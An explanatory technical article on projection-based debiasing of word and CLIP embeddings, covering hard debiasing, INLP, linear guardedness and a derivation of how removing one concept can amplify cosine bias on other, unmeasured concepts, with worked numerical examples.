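# Projection-Based Debiasing of Embeddings and Its Effects on Biases Nobody Measured

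## Embeddings, concept directions and the projection that removes them

An embedding is a vector, typically a list of several hundred numbers, that a machine-learning model uses to represent a word, sentence or image. Projection-based debiasing methods aim to remove a concept, such as gender, from embeddings. They look for the directions in embedding space that encode the concept and subtract each embedding's component along those directions. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) made the technique widely known as a remedy for gender stereotypes in word embeddings. Researchers have since applied it to language models and to models that match images with text.

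The subtraction also unintentionally changes how an embedding relates to other concepts. For example, an image search that no longer favours one gender may favour one race more strongly than before. *Wring Out the Bias* (Gerych, Parent and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an instance of the "whac-a-mole dilemma", a 2023 term for cases where suppressing one bias strengthens another. The increase is hardest to catch when it affects a bias that nobody thought to measure.

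### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied vectors from word2vec, a program that assigns each word a vector based on the words that occur around it. Trained on Google News articles, it had produced a 300-number vector for each of 3 million English words and phrases. Words with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together, and differences between vectors often match relations between words. "Man" minus "woman" roughly equals "king" minus "queen", so arithmetic can complete the analogy "man is to king as woman is to ...". The same arithmetic completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to ..." with "homemaker".

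The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. It depends only on the angle between the vectors, not on their lengths.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a model with an image encoder and a text encoder that map pictures and sentences into the same vector space. The researchers trained both encoders on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 pairs to raise the cosine similarity between every image and its own text and lower it for all the mismatched combinations.

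A model of this kind can label photographs without any training on those labels, which researchers call zero-shot classification. The user writes a short text for each candidate label, such as "A photo of a dog", and the model picks the label whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to that of the photograph. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy this way, matching the original ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on 1.28 million labelled examples. In image search, the model embeds a text query and ranks a collection of images by their similarity to it. In both uses the text embedding works as the weights of a linear classifier, so editing the embedding changes the classifier.

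### Finding a concept direction

Removing a concept first requires finding its concept subspace, the set of directions taken to encode it. The subspace is often a single line, but sometimes it has one group direction for each group within the concept, such as "indoors" and "outdoors" for the concept of background.

The simplest candidate for a gender direction is the difference between two word vectors, "she" minus "he". A single pair is noisy because words have other uses. "Man" is also an exclamation and a verb, and "grandfather" is a verb in discussions of regulation. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took ten pairs, including "woman" and "man", "daughter" and "son", and "Mary" and "John", and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first component, which they took as the gender direction, accounted for most of the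 variance in the ten differences. Random vectors showed no such dominant component.

A concept direction can also be computed from averages. Dev (2020), in *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment*, took the difference between the average vector of ten common female names and that of ten common male names. The result had a cosine similarity of 0.809 with a direction computed from word pairs, an angle of about 36 degrees. Two sensible procedures for the same concept thus gave noticeably different directions, and removing one would remove only about 65% of the squared length of the other. For images, Gerych and colleagues average the embeddings of labelled photographs of each group. They found that these directions debiased better than directions from text.

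Using text prompts requires no labelled photographs. Gerych and colleagues embed prompts such as "a photo of a man", subtract the embeddings of neutral prompts such as "a photo of a person", and average the differences. In *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023) also start with prompts that name the groups, but warn that a few prompts may describe a concept poorly. They adjust the projection using pairs such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor", whose embeddings should be similar once gender is removed.

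A last method finds the directions by training linear classifiers. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) train one to predict gender from the embeddings, and its weights give the direction its predictions depend on. They project that direction out, train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, a condition known as linear guardedness. They ran 35 rounds on word vectors and concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues removed only one.

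Directions found for one concept can carry information about another, so removing more of them can erase information about both. In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the same iterative procedure to CLIP embeddings of face photographs. After they removed five race directions, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 71% to 27% for race but stayed at 95% for gender. After they removed ten, accuracy fell to 19% for race, close to the 14% expected from random guessing among seven groups, and to 68% for gender. These figures measure how easily a classifier can read a concept from the embeddings, which is different from measuring bias.

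### The projection formula

Let A be a matrix whose columns are the vectors that span the concept subspace C. Projection debiasing replaces an embedding v with

v′ = v − P_C v, where P_C = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ.

The term P_C v is the part of v that lies in the subspace. For a single direction c of length 1, it equals (v · c)c.

Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers, the first for gender and the second for a connection with hospitals, and that "nurse" has the embedding v = (0.6, 0.8). The gender direction is c = (1, 0), so P_C v = (0.6, 0) and v′ = (0, 0.8). The cosine similarity with the gender direction drops from 0.6 to 0, while the similarity with the hospital direction, (0, 1), rises from 0.8 to 1. The second similarity rises because the vector is now shorter and its hospital coordinate is unchanged, which is the effect that the amplification factor measures.

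Concept directions rarely run along a coordinate axis, but this makes the computation no harder. If c = (1, 1) and v = (3, 1), then v · c = 4 and c · c = 2, so P_C v = (4/2)c = (2, 2). Subtracting this from v gives v′ = (1, −1), which is perpendicular to c.

v′ is the closest vector to v that has no component in the subspace. For this reason, Ravfogel and colleagues describe orthogonal projection as the least harmful linear way to remove the information a classifier has used. However, this guarantee is about distance, and most applications compare the angles between vectors.

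The result also depends on the columns of A. If A holds only the difference between two group vectors of equal length, v′ is equally similar to both groups. If A holds the two group vectors themselves, v′ is perpendicular to each, and the projection also removes whatever the groups have in common. For example, "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman" share much of their meaning, including the presence of a person. Subtracting a neutral prompt beforehand limits that loss.

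### Hard debiasing, the 2016 procedure

Bolukbasi and colleagues used projection as one step in a longer procedure, now usually called hard debiasing. They first identify the gender direction from the ten word pairs. They then neutralise every word that ought to have no gender by projecting out the gender direction and rescaling the result to length 1. In the example, projection changes "nurse" from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8), and rescaling changes it to (0, 1).

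This requires deciding which words have a gender by definition. Starting from dictionary definitions, the researchers picked 218 gender-specific words, such as "brother" and "businesswoman", out of a vocabulary of 26,377. They trained a linear classifier on these labels and applied it to the full 3 million entries, which yielded 6,449 gender-specific words, and they treated the rest as neutral. The researchers acknowledge that the choice is partly subjective.

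The final step, equalising, concerns pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", which should keep their gender but differ in nothing else. For each pair the procedure computes the average vector μ and removes its gender component, leaving ν. With w_B and μ_B as the gender components of a word w and of the average, each word in the pair becomes

w′ = ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) · (w_B − μ_B) / ‖w_B − μ_B‖.

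If "female" is (0.8, 0.6) and "male" is (0.28, 0.96), both lie on the female side of the gender axis, as the two words did in the Google News vectors. Their average is (0.54, 0.78), so ν is (0, 0.78), and "female" moves to about (0.63, 0.78) and "male" to about (−0.63, 0.78). The neutralised "nurse" at (0, 1) now has a similarity of 0.78 to each. Before the procedure, the similarity of "nurse" was 0.96 to "female" and 0.94 to "male".

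The researchers tested the outcome by generating 150 analogies to "she" and "he" and having ten crowd workers judge each one. The share that at least half the workers considered stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. Scores on three general tests of word similarity and analogy hardly changed. Dev later compared hard debiasing with plain projection of every word in the vocabulary, gendered or not, and found that plain projection removed more bias on her tests.

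### Where projection is in use

*Solving the “Whac-a-mole dilemma”*, an article from MIT's computer science department, calls projection the most commonly used way to debias vision-language models such as CLIP. Zhao and colleagues apply it to labelling, image search and image generation. For language models, *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) includes projection in a software package that works with the widely used Hugging Face transformers library, usually removing a single direction found by principal component analysis. Projection also has uses outside social bias. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) proposes subtracting the main directions of caption text from image embeddings, so that a model describes what is in the picture and hallucinates less.

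### Three measures of bias

Cosine bias is a property of a single embedding. For an embedding v and two group directions c₁ and c₂, Gerych and colleagues define it as

bias(v, c₁, c₂) = cos(v, c₁) − cos(v, c₂).

Chuang and colleagues report the similarities needed to compute cosine bias for Waterbirds, a test set of images of land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. The text embedding for one bird class had a similarity of 0.75 to the land prompt and 0.66 to the water prompt, a cosine bias of 0.09 towards land. For the other class, the similarities were 0.65 and 0.70, a bias of 0.05 towards water.

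The demographic parity gap is the difference between a group's share of the top k search results and its share of the whole collection. Gerych and colleagues report it for the group where it is largest. If 30% of a collection shows outdoor scenes and seven of the top ten results do, the gap is 0.4. Because the gap is relative to the collection, it is zero when nine of the top ten results are men and the collection is 90% male. A change in a query's cosine bias changes the gap only if it moves images into or out of the top k.

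Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the group where it performs worst. Each group combines a label with an attribute that should be irrelevant. Waterbirds has four such groups, including water birds on land. The measure helps detect reliance on a shortcut, a feature such as background that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Chuang and colleagues found that a large version of CLIP had an average accuracy of 84.4% but only 45.3% in its worst group. Projecting the background directions out of the label embeddings raised worst-group accuracy to 61.4% and average accuracy to 86.4%.

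### Target, untargeted and unmeasured concepts

The target concept is the one an edit is meant to neutralise. Every other concept is untargeted. An untargeted concept is unmeasured if the evaluation does not cover it.

In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues noticed that the Google News vectors also held racial stereotypes. Along a direction from "minorities" to "whites", the occupations at the white end included "parliamentarian" and "lawyer", and those at the other end included "butler" and "footballer". They left measuring and removing these biases to future work. They evaluated the edited vectors on gender and general word tests, so race was an unmeasured concept for that edit. In *BendVLM* (2024), by contrast, one experiment removes gender from searches about hair colour and then measures racial bias in the results, so race is untargeted but measured.

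Gerych and colleagues call the concepts that an edit does not account for "unconsidered". Their experiments remove one concept, such as the background of dog photographs, and check another that the edit did not account for, such as breed. Any experiment of this kind needs a label or some other measurement for the second concept, which can therefore only stand in for an unmeasured one.

A held-out concept is a fair stand-in for an unmeasured one in one respect. The projection formula contains no information about the held-out concept, so the edit is the same whether or not a researcher later looks at race. But researchers can hold out only concepts that their datasets record, and these tend to be attributes that people already consider important and can recognise in a picture. An unrecorded concept may be encoded more weakly in the embeddings or overlap more with the target, and the effect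 of projection depends on both. Results for race or dog breed therefore support conclusions about unmeasured concepts only if there is also an argument that the same geometry applies to them.

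## What projection leaves of the bias it targets

After projection, a word vector's inner product with the removed gender direction is exactly zero, so the word has no gender bias by the definition Bolukbasi and colleagues used in 2016. However, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found in *Lipstick on a Pig* that they could still recover most of the gender association from the edited vectors.

### Recovering gender from debiased vectors

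Gonen and Goldberg took the Google News vectors after hard debiasing and excluded words that have a gender by definition, such as "mother" and "queen", which left 26,189 words. They scored each word by its inner product with "he" minus "she" in the original vectors. Words at the male end included "rookie", "burly" and "hero", and words at the female end included "petite", "sassy" and "breastfeeding". The tests took their gender labels from these scores.

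The first test used k-means, an algorithm that groups vectors by closeness without seeing any labels, to sort the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two groups. The groups matched the gender labels for 99.9% of the words with the original vectors and 92.5% with the debiased ones. Random sorting would match about 50%.

In the second test, they trained a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, a classifier that can draw curved boundaries, to predict a word's label from its vector. They used 1,000 strongly gendered words for training and 4,000 others for testing. The classifier's accuracy was 98.25% on the original vectors and 88.88% on the debiased ones. Because the test words were new to it, it must have learned a pattern that many gendered words share.

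The researchers repeated both tests on GN-GloVe, an embedding trained from scratch to concentrate gender in one coordinate that users can drop. Clustering matched the labels for 85.6% of the words, and the classifier reached 96.53% accuracy. The problem therefore also affects methods that target the gender direction during training.

### Why "nurse" stays near "receptionist"

Gonen and Goldberg give "nurse" as an example. After debiasing it is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The reason is that projection changes the relation between two words very little. If c is a gender direction of length 1, the inner product of two words u and w after projection is

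u′ · w′ = u · w − (u · c)(w · c).

Only the product of the two gender components disappears. Everything else that the words have in common remains.

Suppose each embedding has three numbers, which represent gender (positive for female), contact with patients and visitors, and organising other people. Let "nurse" be (1, 3, 0), "receptionist" (1, 2, 1) and "captain" (−1, 1, 3). The cosine similarity of "nurse" is 0.90 to "receptionist" and 0.19 to "captain". After projection sets the first number to zero, the similarities are 0.89 and 0.32. "Nurse" is still much closer to "receptionist", and a classifier can still separate the two female-associated words from "captain" by comparing the second number with the third. This works because contact with patients and visitors predicts gender in this vocabulary, even though nobody would list it as part of the concept of gender.

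The same effect appears in the real vectors. For each word, Gonen and Goldberg computed the share of its nearest neighbours that were originally male-biased. Across a list of professions, the correlation between this share and the profession's original gender score was 0.747 before debiasing and 0.606 after.

One objection is that some of this clustering simply reflects what the words mean. "Bra" and "breastfeeding" ought to be close to each other in any useful embedding. Ravfogel and colleagues make a similar point about "chemist", which may keep male-biased neighbours only because other scientific words were originally male-biased. Gonen and Goldberg are more concerned with how models use the vectors. Whatever the reason for the clustering, a program that screens CVs could learn to favour words typical of male applicants without relying on "he" or "she". The disagreement is partly about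 the purpose of debiasing. Hard debiasing makes neutral words equally similar to "he" and "she", but it doesn't stop a later model from inferring gender.

### The Debiasing Theorem

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proved a guarantee for projection in models such as word2vec and GloVe, which implicitly factorise a matrix M. Each entry of M is a statistic based on how often two words occur together in the training text. Every word has a word vector and a context vector, and the entry for words w and x is approximately the inner product of w with the context vector of x, written x_c.

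Let S be a set of word pairs, such as ("man", "woman"). A word w is unbiased with respect to S if, for every pair (x, y) in S, M has the same entry for w with x as for w with y. By the theorem, if one projects the subspace spanned by all the differences x − y out of the vector for every word outside S, the matrix rebuilt from the new vectors is unbiased with respect to S. The result is equivalent to training on a text without the bias.

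The proof takes one line:

M(w, x) − M(w, y) = w · (x_c − y_c) = λ w · (x − y).

The first equality holds if the inner products reproduce M exactly. The second holds if every context vector is the same multiple λ of the corresponding word vector. Projection makes w · (x − y) zero, so the two entries become equal.

Hard debiasing does not meet these conditions. It removes one principal component of the ten differences, while the theorem requires removing their whole span. The theorem also requires the vectors to keep their original lengths before projection, because rescaled vectors no longer reproduce M.

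The assumption that word vectors reproduce M exactly is also an idealisation, and it is least accurate for stereotyped words. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the gender association implied by word counts in Wikipedia with the association in word2vec vectors trained on the same text. For 200 neutral words, the average strength was 0.125 in the text and 0.119 in the vectors. For 68 stereotyped words, the average rose from 0.253 in the text to 0.450 in the vectors, and the association for "nurse" rose from 0.190 to 1.047. The researchers attribute the increase to shared contexts, which can bring two words' vectors closer even if the words rarely occur near each other.

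The most important limit is that the guarantee covers only the pairs in S. In the earlier two-number example, projection changed "nurse" from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8). If "woman" minus "man" is (1, 0), its inner product with the new vector is 0. But if "policewoman" minus "policeman" is (1, 0.5), the inner product is 0.4, so "nurse" still leans towards "policewoman". Adding the second pair to S would remove this bias too, but in two dimensions it would also reduce the vector to zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that pairs outside S may explain why Gonen and Goldberg could still cluster words by gender.

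Bias also survives in words that the procedure never edits. Hard debiasing exempts words that a classifier has marked as gendered by definition. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that this list included "wolf cub" and omitted "godfather". Among strongly gendered analogies, debiasing with the list preserved 80.0% of the stereotyped ones and only 16.5% of appropriate ones such as "king" and "queen". They then kept the projection method but edited a word only if it aligned more with a direction computed from stereotyped analogies than with the gender direction. This preserved 36.7% of the stereotyped analogies and 94.9% of the appropriate ones.

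### Removing more principal components

Since one component does not cover the whole span, a natural remedy is to remove more of them. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (June 2026) measured the effect in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, using vectors from word2vec, GloVe and FastText. They computed the principal components of the differences between gendered word pairs. The first component accounted for about 48% of the variance, the first five for nearly 80% and the first ten for more than 93%. They then removed the components both cumulatively and one at a time.

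They measured direct bias as the average absolute inner product between neutral words and the gender direction. In all three sets of vectors, it fell almost to zero once they removed the first component and stayed there. Removing any later component on its own made almost no difference. This is weak evidence that the bias was gone, because the first component is the usual estimate of the gender direction. Removing a direction and then measuring along it, or close to it, gives a value near zero however much bias remains elsewhere.

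Their second measure was the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which uses cosine similarity to compare how strongly two sets of words, such as male and female names, are associated with two others, such as career and family words. WEAT scores fell more slowly than direct bias, and sometimes rose again as more components were removed. The pattern differed between the three sets of vectors, and no single component had a strong effect. Kresin and colleagues conclude that these associations are spread across many directions. This fits Gonen and Goldberg's earlier finding that male and female names kept significantly different associations with career and family words after hard debiasing.

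However, changes in WEAT scores are hard to interpret. Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that the choice of words can reverse the test's result. For example, "door" scores as more male than "curtain" if the comparison words are "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female if they are "man" and "woman".

Schlender and Spanakis (2020), in *'Thy algorithm shalt not bear false witness'*, found that how well debiasing appears to work also depends on the measure. When they used hard debiasing to remove religious bias from word2vec vectors, the WEAT score fell from 0.395 to 0.001. A second measure, based on the average cosine distance between religious words and words for various topics, barely changed, from 0.118 to 0.110, where 0 is ideal. That average can stay high even if all religions become equally distant from a topic, so it does not show that unequal treatment remained. The results for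 each religion are more informative, because the distances improved for Judaism but became slightly worse for Christianity and Islam.

As Kresin and colleagues removed more components, the average distance between a word's old and new vectors grew steadily. This has to happen, since each removed component adds its own squared length to the squared distance. Words also kept fewer of their original nearest neighbours, which is more informative. Removing components after the first damaged the relations between words without consistently reducing bias.

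### Iterative nullspace projection

The components in that study came from word pairs that people had chosen. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the repeated train-and-project method of Ravfogel and colleagues, learns its directions from a larger set of labelled vectors. Each round projects the embeddings onto the latest classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors whose inner product with its weight vector is zero. The next weight vector is therefore perpendicular to all the earlier ones. After n rounds, with the weight vectors w₁ to wₙ rescaled to length 1, the combined projection is

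P = I − w₁w₁ᵀ − … − wₙwₙᵀ, where I is the identity matrix.

For a concept with two groups, each round removes one dimension.

"Null It Out" applied INLP to GloVe vectors, using the 7,500 most male-biased words, the 7,500 most female-biased words and 7,500 neutral ones. A linear classifier could at first tell the male-biased from the female-biased words with 100% accuracy, but after 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%, about chance. Learned directions removed more of the gender information than hand-picked ones. Accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP, but only to 80.7% after removing ten differences between word pairs such as "woman" and "man".

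INLP also passed the clustering test that hard debiasing had failed, reducing the overlap between k-means clusters and gender from 100% to 0.31%. But the words' neighbours changed much less. For professions, the correlation between a word's original gender bias and the share of its neighbours that were gender-biased fell from 0.852 to 0.734.

Ravfogel and colleagues then tested INLP on a practical task, predicting a person's occupation from a short biography. They used 393,423 web biographies covering 28 occupations and represented each text by its word counts, by the sum of its word vectors, or by an embedding from the language model BERT. After removing gender, they trained the occupation classifier on the edited representations. For each occupation, they calculated the share of men and the share of women whom the classifier identified correctly. Their bias measure is the root mean square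 of the differences between these two shares across all occupations.

| Representation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gender gap before | Gender gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 |
| Word vectors | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| BERT | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |

The gap fell by 39% to 52%, and two of the three classifiers lost more than five points of accuracy. Before INLP, the BERT classifier's advantage for women in an occupation correlated strongly with the share of women in it (0.883). Afterwards the correlation was 0.470, so INLP substantially reduced the classifier's use of gender stereotypes but did not end it.

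Gender may not occupy dozens of separate directions, despite the number of rounds INLP takes to remove it. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) removed a single direction, the difference between the average male-biased vector and the average female-biased vector. This lowered a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, a level that INLP reached only after 14 rounds. It also changed fewer neighbours of randomly chosen words, 8 out of 120 compared with 43 for INLP.

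INLP's one apparent advantage was that it raised the correlation between the vectors' similarities and human judgements of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489. But Haghighatkhah and colleagues obtained an average of 0.478 by following their single projection with 34 random ones. The improvement therefore seems to come from reducing the number of dimensions, and we can infer little about gender from it.

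### Linear guardedness and nonlinear classifiers

Removing one direction can be enough to make embeddings linearly guarded. Embeddings are linearly guarded if no linear predictor of the concept achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss function, such as the one used in logistic regression. *LEACE* (2023) calls the loss of that best constant prediction the trivially attainable loss. For a concept with two groups, embeddings are linearly guarded exactly when the average embedding is the same in both groups. Removing the direction of the difference between the averages makes them equal in one step.

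Two groups can have the same average embedding and still differ in other ways. Suppose that a dataset has four equally common embeddings, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) for women and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) for men. Both groups have the average (0, 0), so the data are linearly guarded, and logistic regression gives everyone a 50% probability of being a woman. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, so a nonlinear classifier can classify everyone correctly. The definition of linear guardedness refers to loss rather than accuracy because a straight line can still put three of these four points on the correct side, which gives 75% accuracy.

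Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, used a similar arrangement to show that even a linear model with several output classes can leak the concept. If the model has four classes, one for each of the four points, the predicted class reveals the person's gender. They proved that, under certain assumptions, this cannot happen in tasks with two classes. In experiments on biographies, they removed gender linearly and then searched for labels that would reveal it. Sets of four to eight labels recovered almost all the gender information. They designed these labels to reveal gender, so the result shows that leakage is possible, but not how much an ordinary occupation classifier leaks.

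Real embeddings contain such nonlinear information. After 35 rounds of INLP, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a neural network with one hidden layer on the word vectors, and it recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. After the single projection of Haghighatkhah and colleagues, the figure was 81.6%. A support vector machine with an RBF kernel, the type of classifier Gonen and Goldberg had used, did no better than chance after INLP, so the failure of one nonlinear classifier does not prove that the information is gone.

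He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found the same contrast in image embeddings. They applied LEACE, a linear erasure method, to embeddings of celebrity photographs from four image encoders, using 85 pairs of attributes. They measured how often a classifier ranked a random image with the erased attribute above one without it, where 50% is chance. On new images, linear classifiers averaged 54% to 55%, depending on the encoder, and neural networks averaged 86% to 90%.

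Linear guardedness over a whole dataset can also fail within parts of it. Suppose that 80% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 20% are surgeons, and that the shares are reversed for men. A linear score rates nurses one point above surgeons of the same gender. Women then average 0.8 points above female surgeons, and men average 0.2 points above male surgeons. Guardedness requires the averages for women and men to be equal, so male nurses must score 0.6 points above female nurses. Anyone who knows a person is a nurse can use the score to guess their gender.

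He and colleagues proved that this conflict arises whenever a task label and a concept are statistically associated. If the embeddings are linearly guarded overall and keep a linear signal for the task, they must leak the concept linearly within at least one task group. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated the problem in their 2020 biography experiment. They trained each gender classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen occupation so that the projection would also remove gender differences within occupations.

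Some newer methods try to remove nonlinear information as well, which can reduce accuracy on other tasks. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports tests on biographies. When the projection kept 200 dimensions, a classifier recovered gender with 56.8% accuracy, and accuracy on occupations was 68.5%. When it kept 50, accuracy was 54.0% on gender and 54.2% on occupations. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports a better balance. Three types of nonlinear classifier recovered gender only 0.6 to 3.1 points more accurately than always guessing the same gender, which is right 53.7% of the time, while accuracy on occupations stayed between 73.3% and 75.4%. Unlike the guarantee for linear classifiers, these figures apply only to the classifiers tested.

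## How projection changes bias on other concepts

As in the "nurse" example, projection shortens an embedding, which can increase its cosine similarity to other concepts. If the removed part contributed to bias on another concept, projection also removes that contribution. Gerych and colleagues combine both effects in one formula.

### Deriving the amplification formula

Let v be an embedding, P_C v its component in the target subspace C, and v′ = v − P_C v the result of projection. Let d₁ and d₂ be the group directions of another concept, such as two dog breeds. Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of d₁ and d₂, so we can set both to 1. By the definition of cosine bias,

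bias(v′, d₁, d₂) = (v′ · d₁ − v′ · d₂) / ‖v′‖.

Substituting v − P_C v for v′ in the numerator gives

bias(v′, d₁, d₂) = (v · d₁ − v · d₂) / ‖v′‖ + (P_C v · d₂ − P_C v · d₁) / ‖v′‖.

Since v · d₁ − v · d₂ equals ‖v‖ times the old bias,

bias(v′, d₁, d₂) = (‖v‖ / ‖v′‖) · bias(v, d₁, d₂) + (P_C v · d₂ − P_C v · d₁) / ‖v′‖.

The ratio ‖v‖ / ‖v′‖ is the amplification factor, and the last fraction is the altering term. The altering term is zero when the removed component is equally similar to d₁ and d₂, which is always true if the two concept subspaces are perpendicular.

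The amplification factor depends only on the removed share, s = ‖P_C v‖² / ‖v‖². The removed component is perpendicular to what remains, so ‖v‖² = ‖P_C v‖² + ‖v′‖² by Pythagoras' theorem. Therefore ‖v′‖ = ‖v‖√(1 − s), and the factor is 1/√(1 − s). In the table below, √s is the cosine similarity between the embedding and its component in the removed subspace.

| Removed share s | √s | Amplification factor |
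|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.03 |
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 1.12 |
| 0.36 | 0.60 | 1.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.75 | 0.87 | 2.00 |

The factor stays close to 1 when projection removes a small share of an embedding's squared length. It doubles existing biases only when projection removes three quarters.

### A worked example

Suppose each embedding has five numbers, which represent indoors, outdoors, labrador, pit bull and everything else. The query "a photo of a loyal dog" has the embedding v = (0.6, 0, 0.48, 0, 0.64), which has length 1 and leans towards indoor scenes and labradors. The target concept is background, so projection sets the first two numbers to zero. The removed share of the squared length is 0.6² = 0.36, and the result, v′ = (0, 0, 0.48, 0, 0.64), has length 0.8.

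The background bias falls from 0.6 to 0. The bias towards labradors over pit bulls rises from 0.48 to 0.48/0.8 = 0.60, although the projection does not change the labrador coordinate. The similarity to "everything else" rises by the same factor, from 0.64 to 0.80. The query is therefore more biased towards labradors, but not relative to the rest of its meaning.

The breed directions in this example contain no background, but real ones might, for instance if people mostly photograph labradors indoors. The next table uses the same query and projection with different breed directions.

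| Labrador direction | Pit bull direction | Bias before | Bias × 1.25 | Altering term | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.744 | 0.93 | −0.45 | 0.48 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8, 0) | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.96, 0, 0, 0.28, 0) | −0.096 | −0.12 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
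| (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8, 0) | 0.384 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 |

If only labradors lean indoors, part of the query's labrador bias came from its indoor component, and projection lowers the bias from 0.744 to 0.48. If only pit bulls lean indoors, the indoor component was offsetting some of the labrador bias, and projection raises the bias from 0.12 to 0.60. If pit bulls lean indoors more strongly, projection reverses the bias, from 0.096 towards pit bulls to 0.60 towards labradors. If both breeds lean indoors equally, the altering term is zero even though the subspaces overlap.

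Gerych and colleagues ran a similar test on synthetic vectors with two concepts and a separate signal. When the concepts were perpendicular, projecting out one increased bias on the other, and the increase grew with the query's similarity to the removed concept. Their most biased query was an equal mix of the signal and one group direction from each concept. If these three vectors have length 1, projection removes one third of the query's squared length and multiplies the other bias by 1.22. When they tilted the concepts towards or away from each other, projection increased the other bias at some angles and reduced it at others.

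### The removed share in practice

How much projection removes depends heavily on which vectors span the subspace. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) embedded 5,000 captions with CLIP's text encoder and found an average cosine similarity of 0.51 between pairs, whereas random vectors would average about zero. Even captions about different things have a large component in common. For a pair with the average similarity, removing one caption's direction from the other would remove 0.51² = 26% of its squared length, shortening it by a factor of 1.16.

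In the Waterbirds similarities that Chuang and colleagues report, one class embedding had a similarity of 0.75 to the land prompt and 0.66 to the water prompt. Suppose the two prompts have a similarity of 0.8 to each other. Removing both prompts would then remove about 57% of the embedding's squared length and, after renormalization, amplify what remains by a factor of 1.53. Removing only the difference between the prompts would remove 2% and amplify the rest by a factor of 1.01. Either edit would make the class equally similar to land and water. Nearly all of the amplification from removing both prompts would therefore come from removing what they have in common, which has nothing to do with the bias between them.

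Gerych and colleagues do not separate these two parts, but their search results fit this explanation. They subtracted neutral prompts from their text directions, which changed other biases far less than raw averages of images did but also removed less of the target bias.

Similarities between texts and images are usually lower than those between two texts. *CLIPScore* (2021), a measure of caption quality, multiplies CLIP's raw similarities by 2.5 to spread them more evenly between 0 and 1, so most of them must be below about 0.4. If projection removed an image direction from a text embedding that had a similarity of 0.3 to it, the embedding would lose 9% of its squared length, and rescaling it to unit length would multiply what remained by 1.05. For a similarity of 0.4, the factor would be 1.09. The average of many photographs' embeddings can be more similar to a text than a typical photograph's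 embedding is, because averaging cancels what is peculiar to each photograph.

### When projection does not amplify

Gerych and colleagues write that projection "will always amplify biases in all orthogonal subspaces", but in their abstract they write only that it "can amplify" other biases. The stronger statement has three exceptions. A bias of zero stays zero whatever the factor is. If the embedding has no component in the removed subspace, projection leaves it unchanged and the factor is 1. If the embedding lies entirely in that subspace, projection reduces it to the zero vector, for which cosine similarity is undefined.

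The statement also depends on using cosine similarity. If d is perpendicular to the removed subspace, then v′ · d = v · d, so projection would not change the comparison in a system that uses inner products. In the dog example, the inner product of the query with the labrador direction is 0.48 both before and after projection. The bias rises to 0.60 only when we divide by the new length. Hard debiasing does this when it rescales each neutralised word vector to length 1.

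If the concepts are not exactly perpendicular, even a slight overlap can outweigh the amplification. Let b be the original bias, and let b_P be the bias of the removed component, cos(P_C v, d₁) − cos(P_C v, d₂). The formula then becomes

bias(v′, d₁, d₂) = (b − √s · b_P) / √(1 − s).

When b is positive, the new value is lower than the old one if

b_P > b · (1 − √(1 − s)) / √s.

This threshold follows from the formula, although it is not in the paper. b_P only has to exceed one third of b when the removed share is 0.36, and 11% of b when the share is 0.05. For a bias of 0.09, about the size of the larger Waterbirds bias, the thresholds are 0.03 and 0.01.

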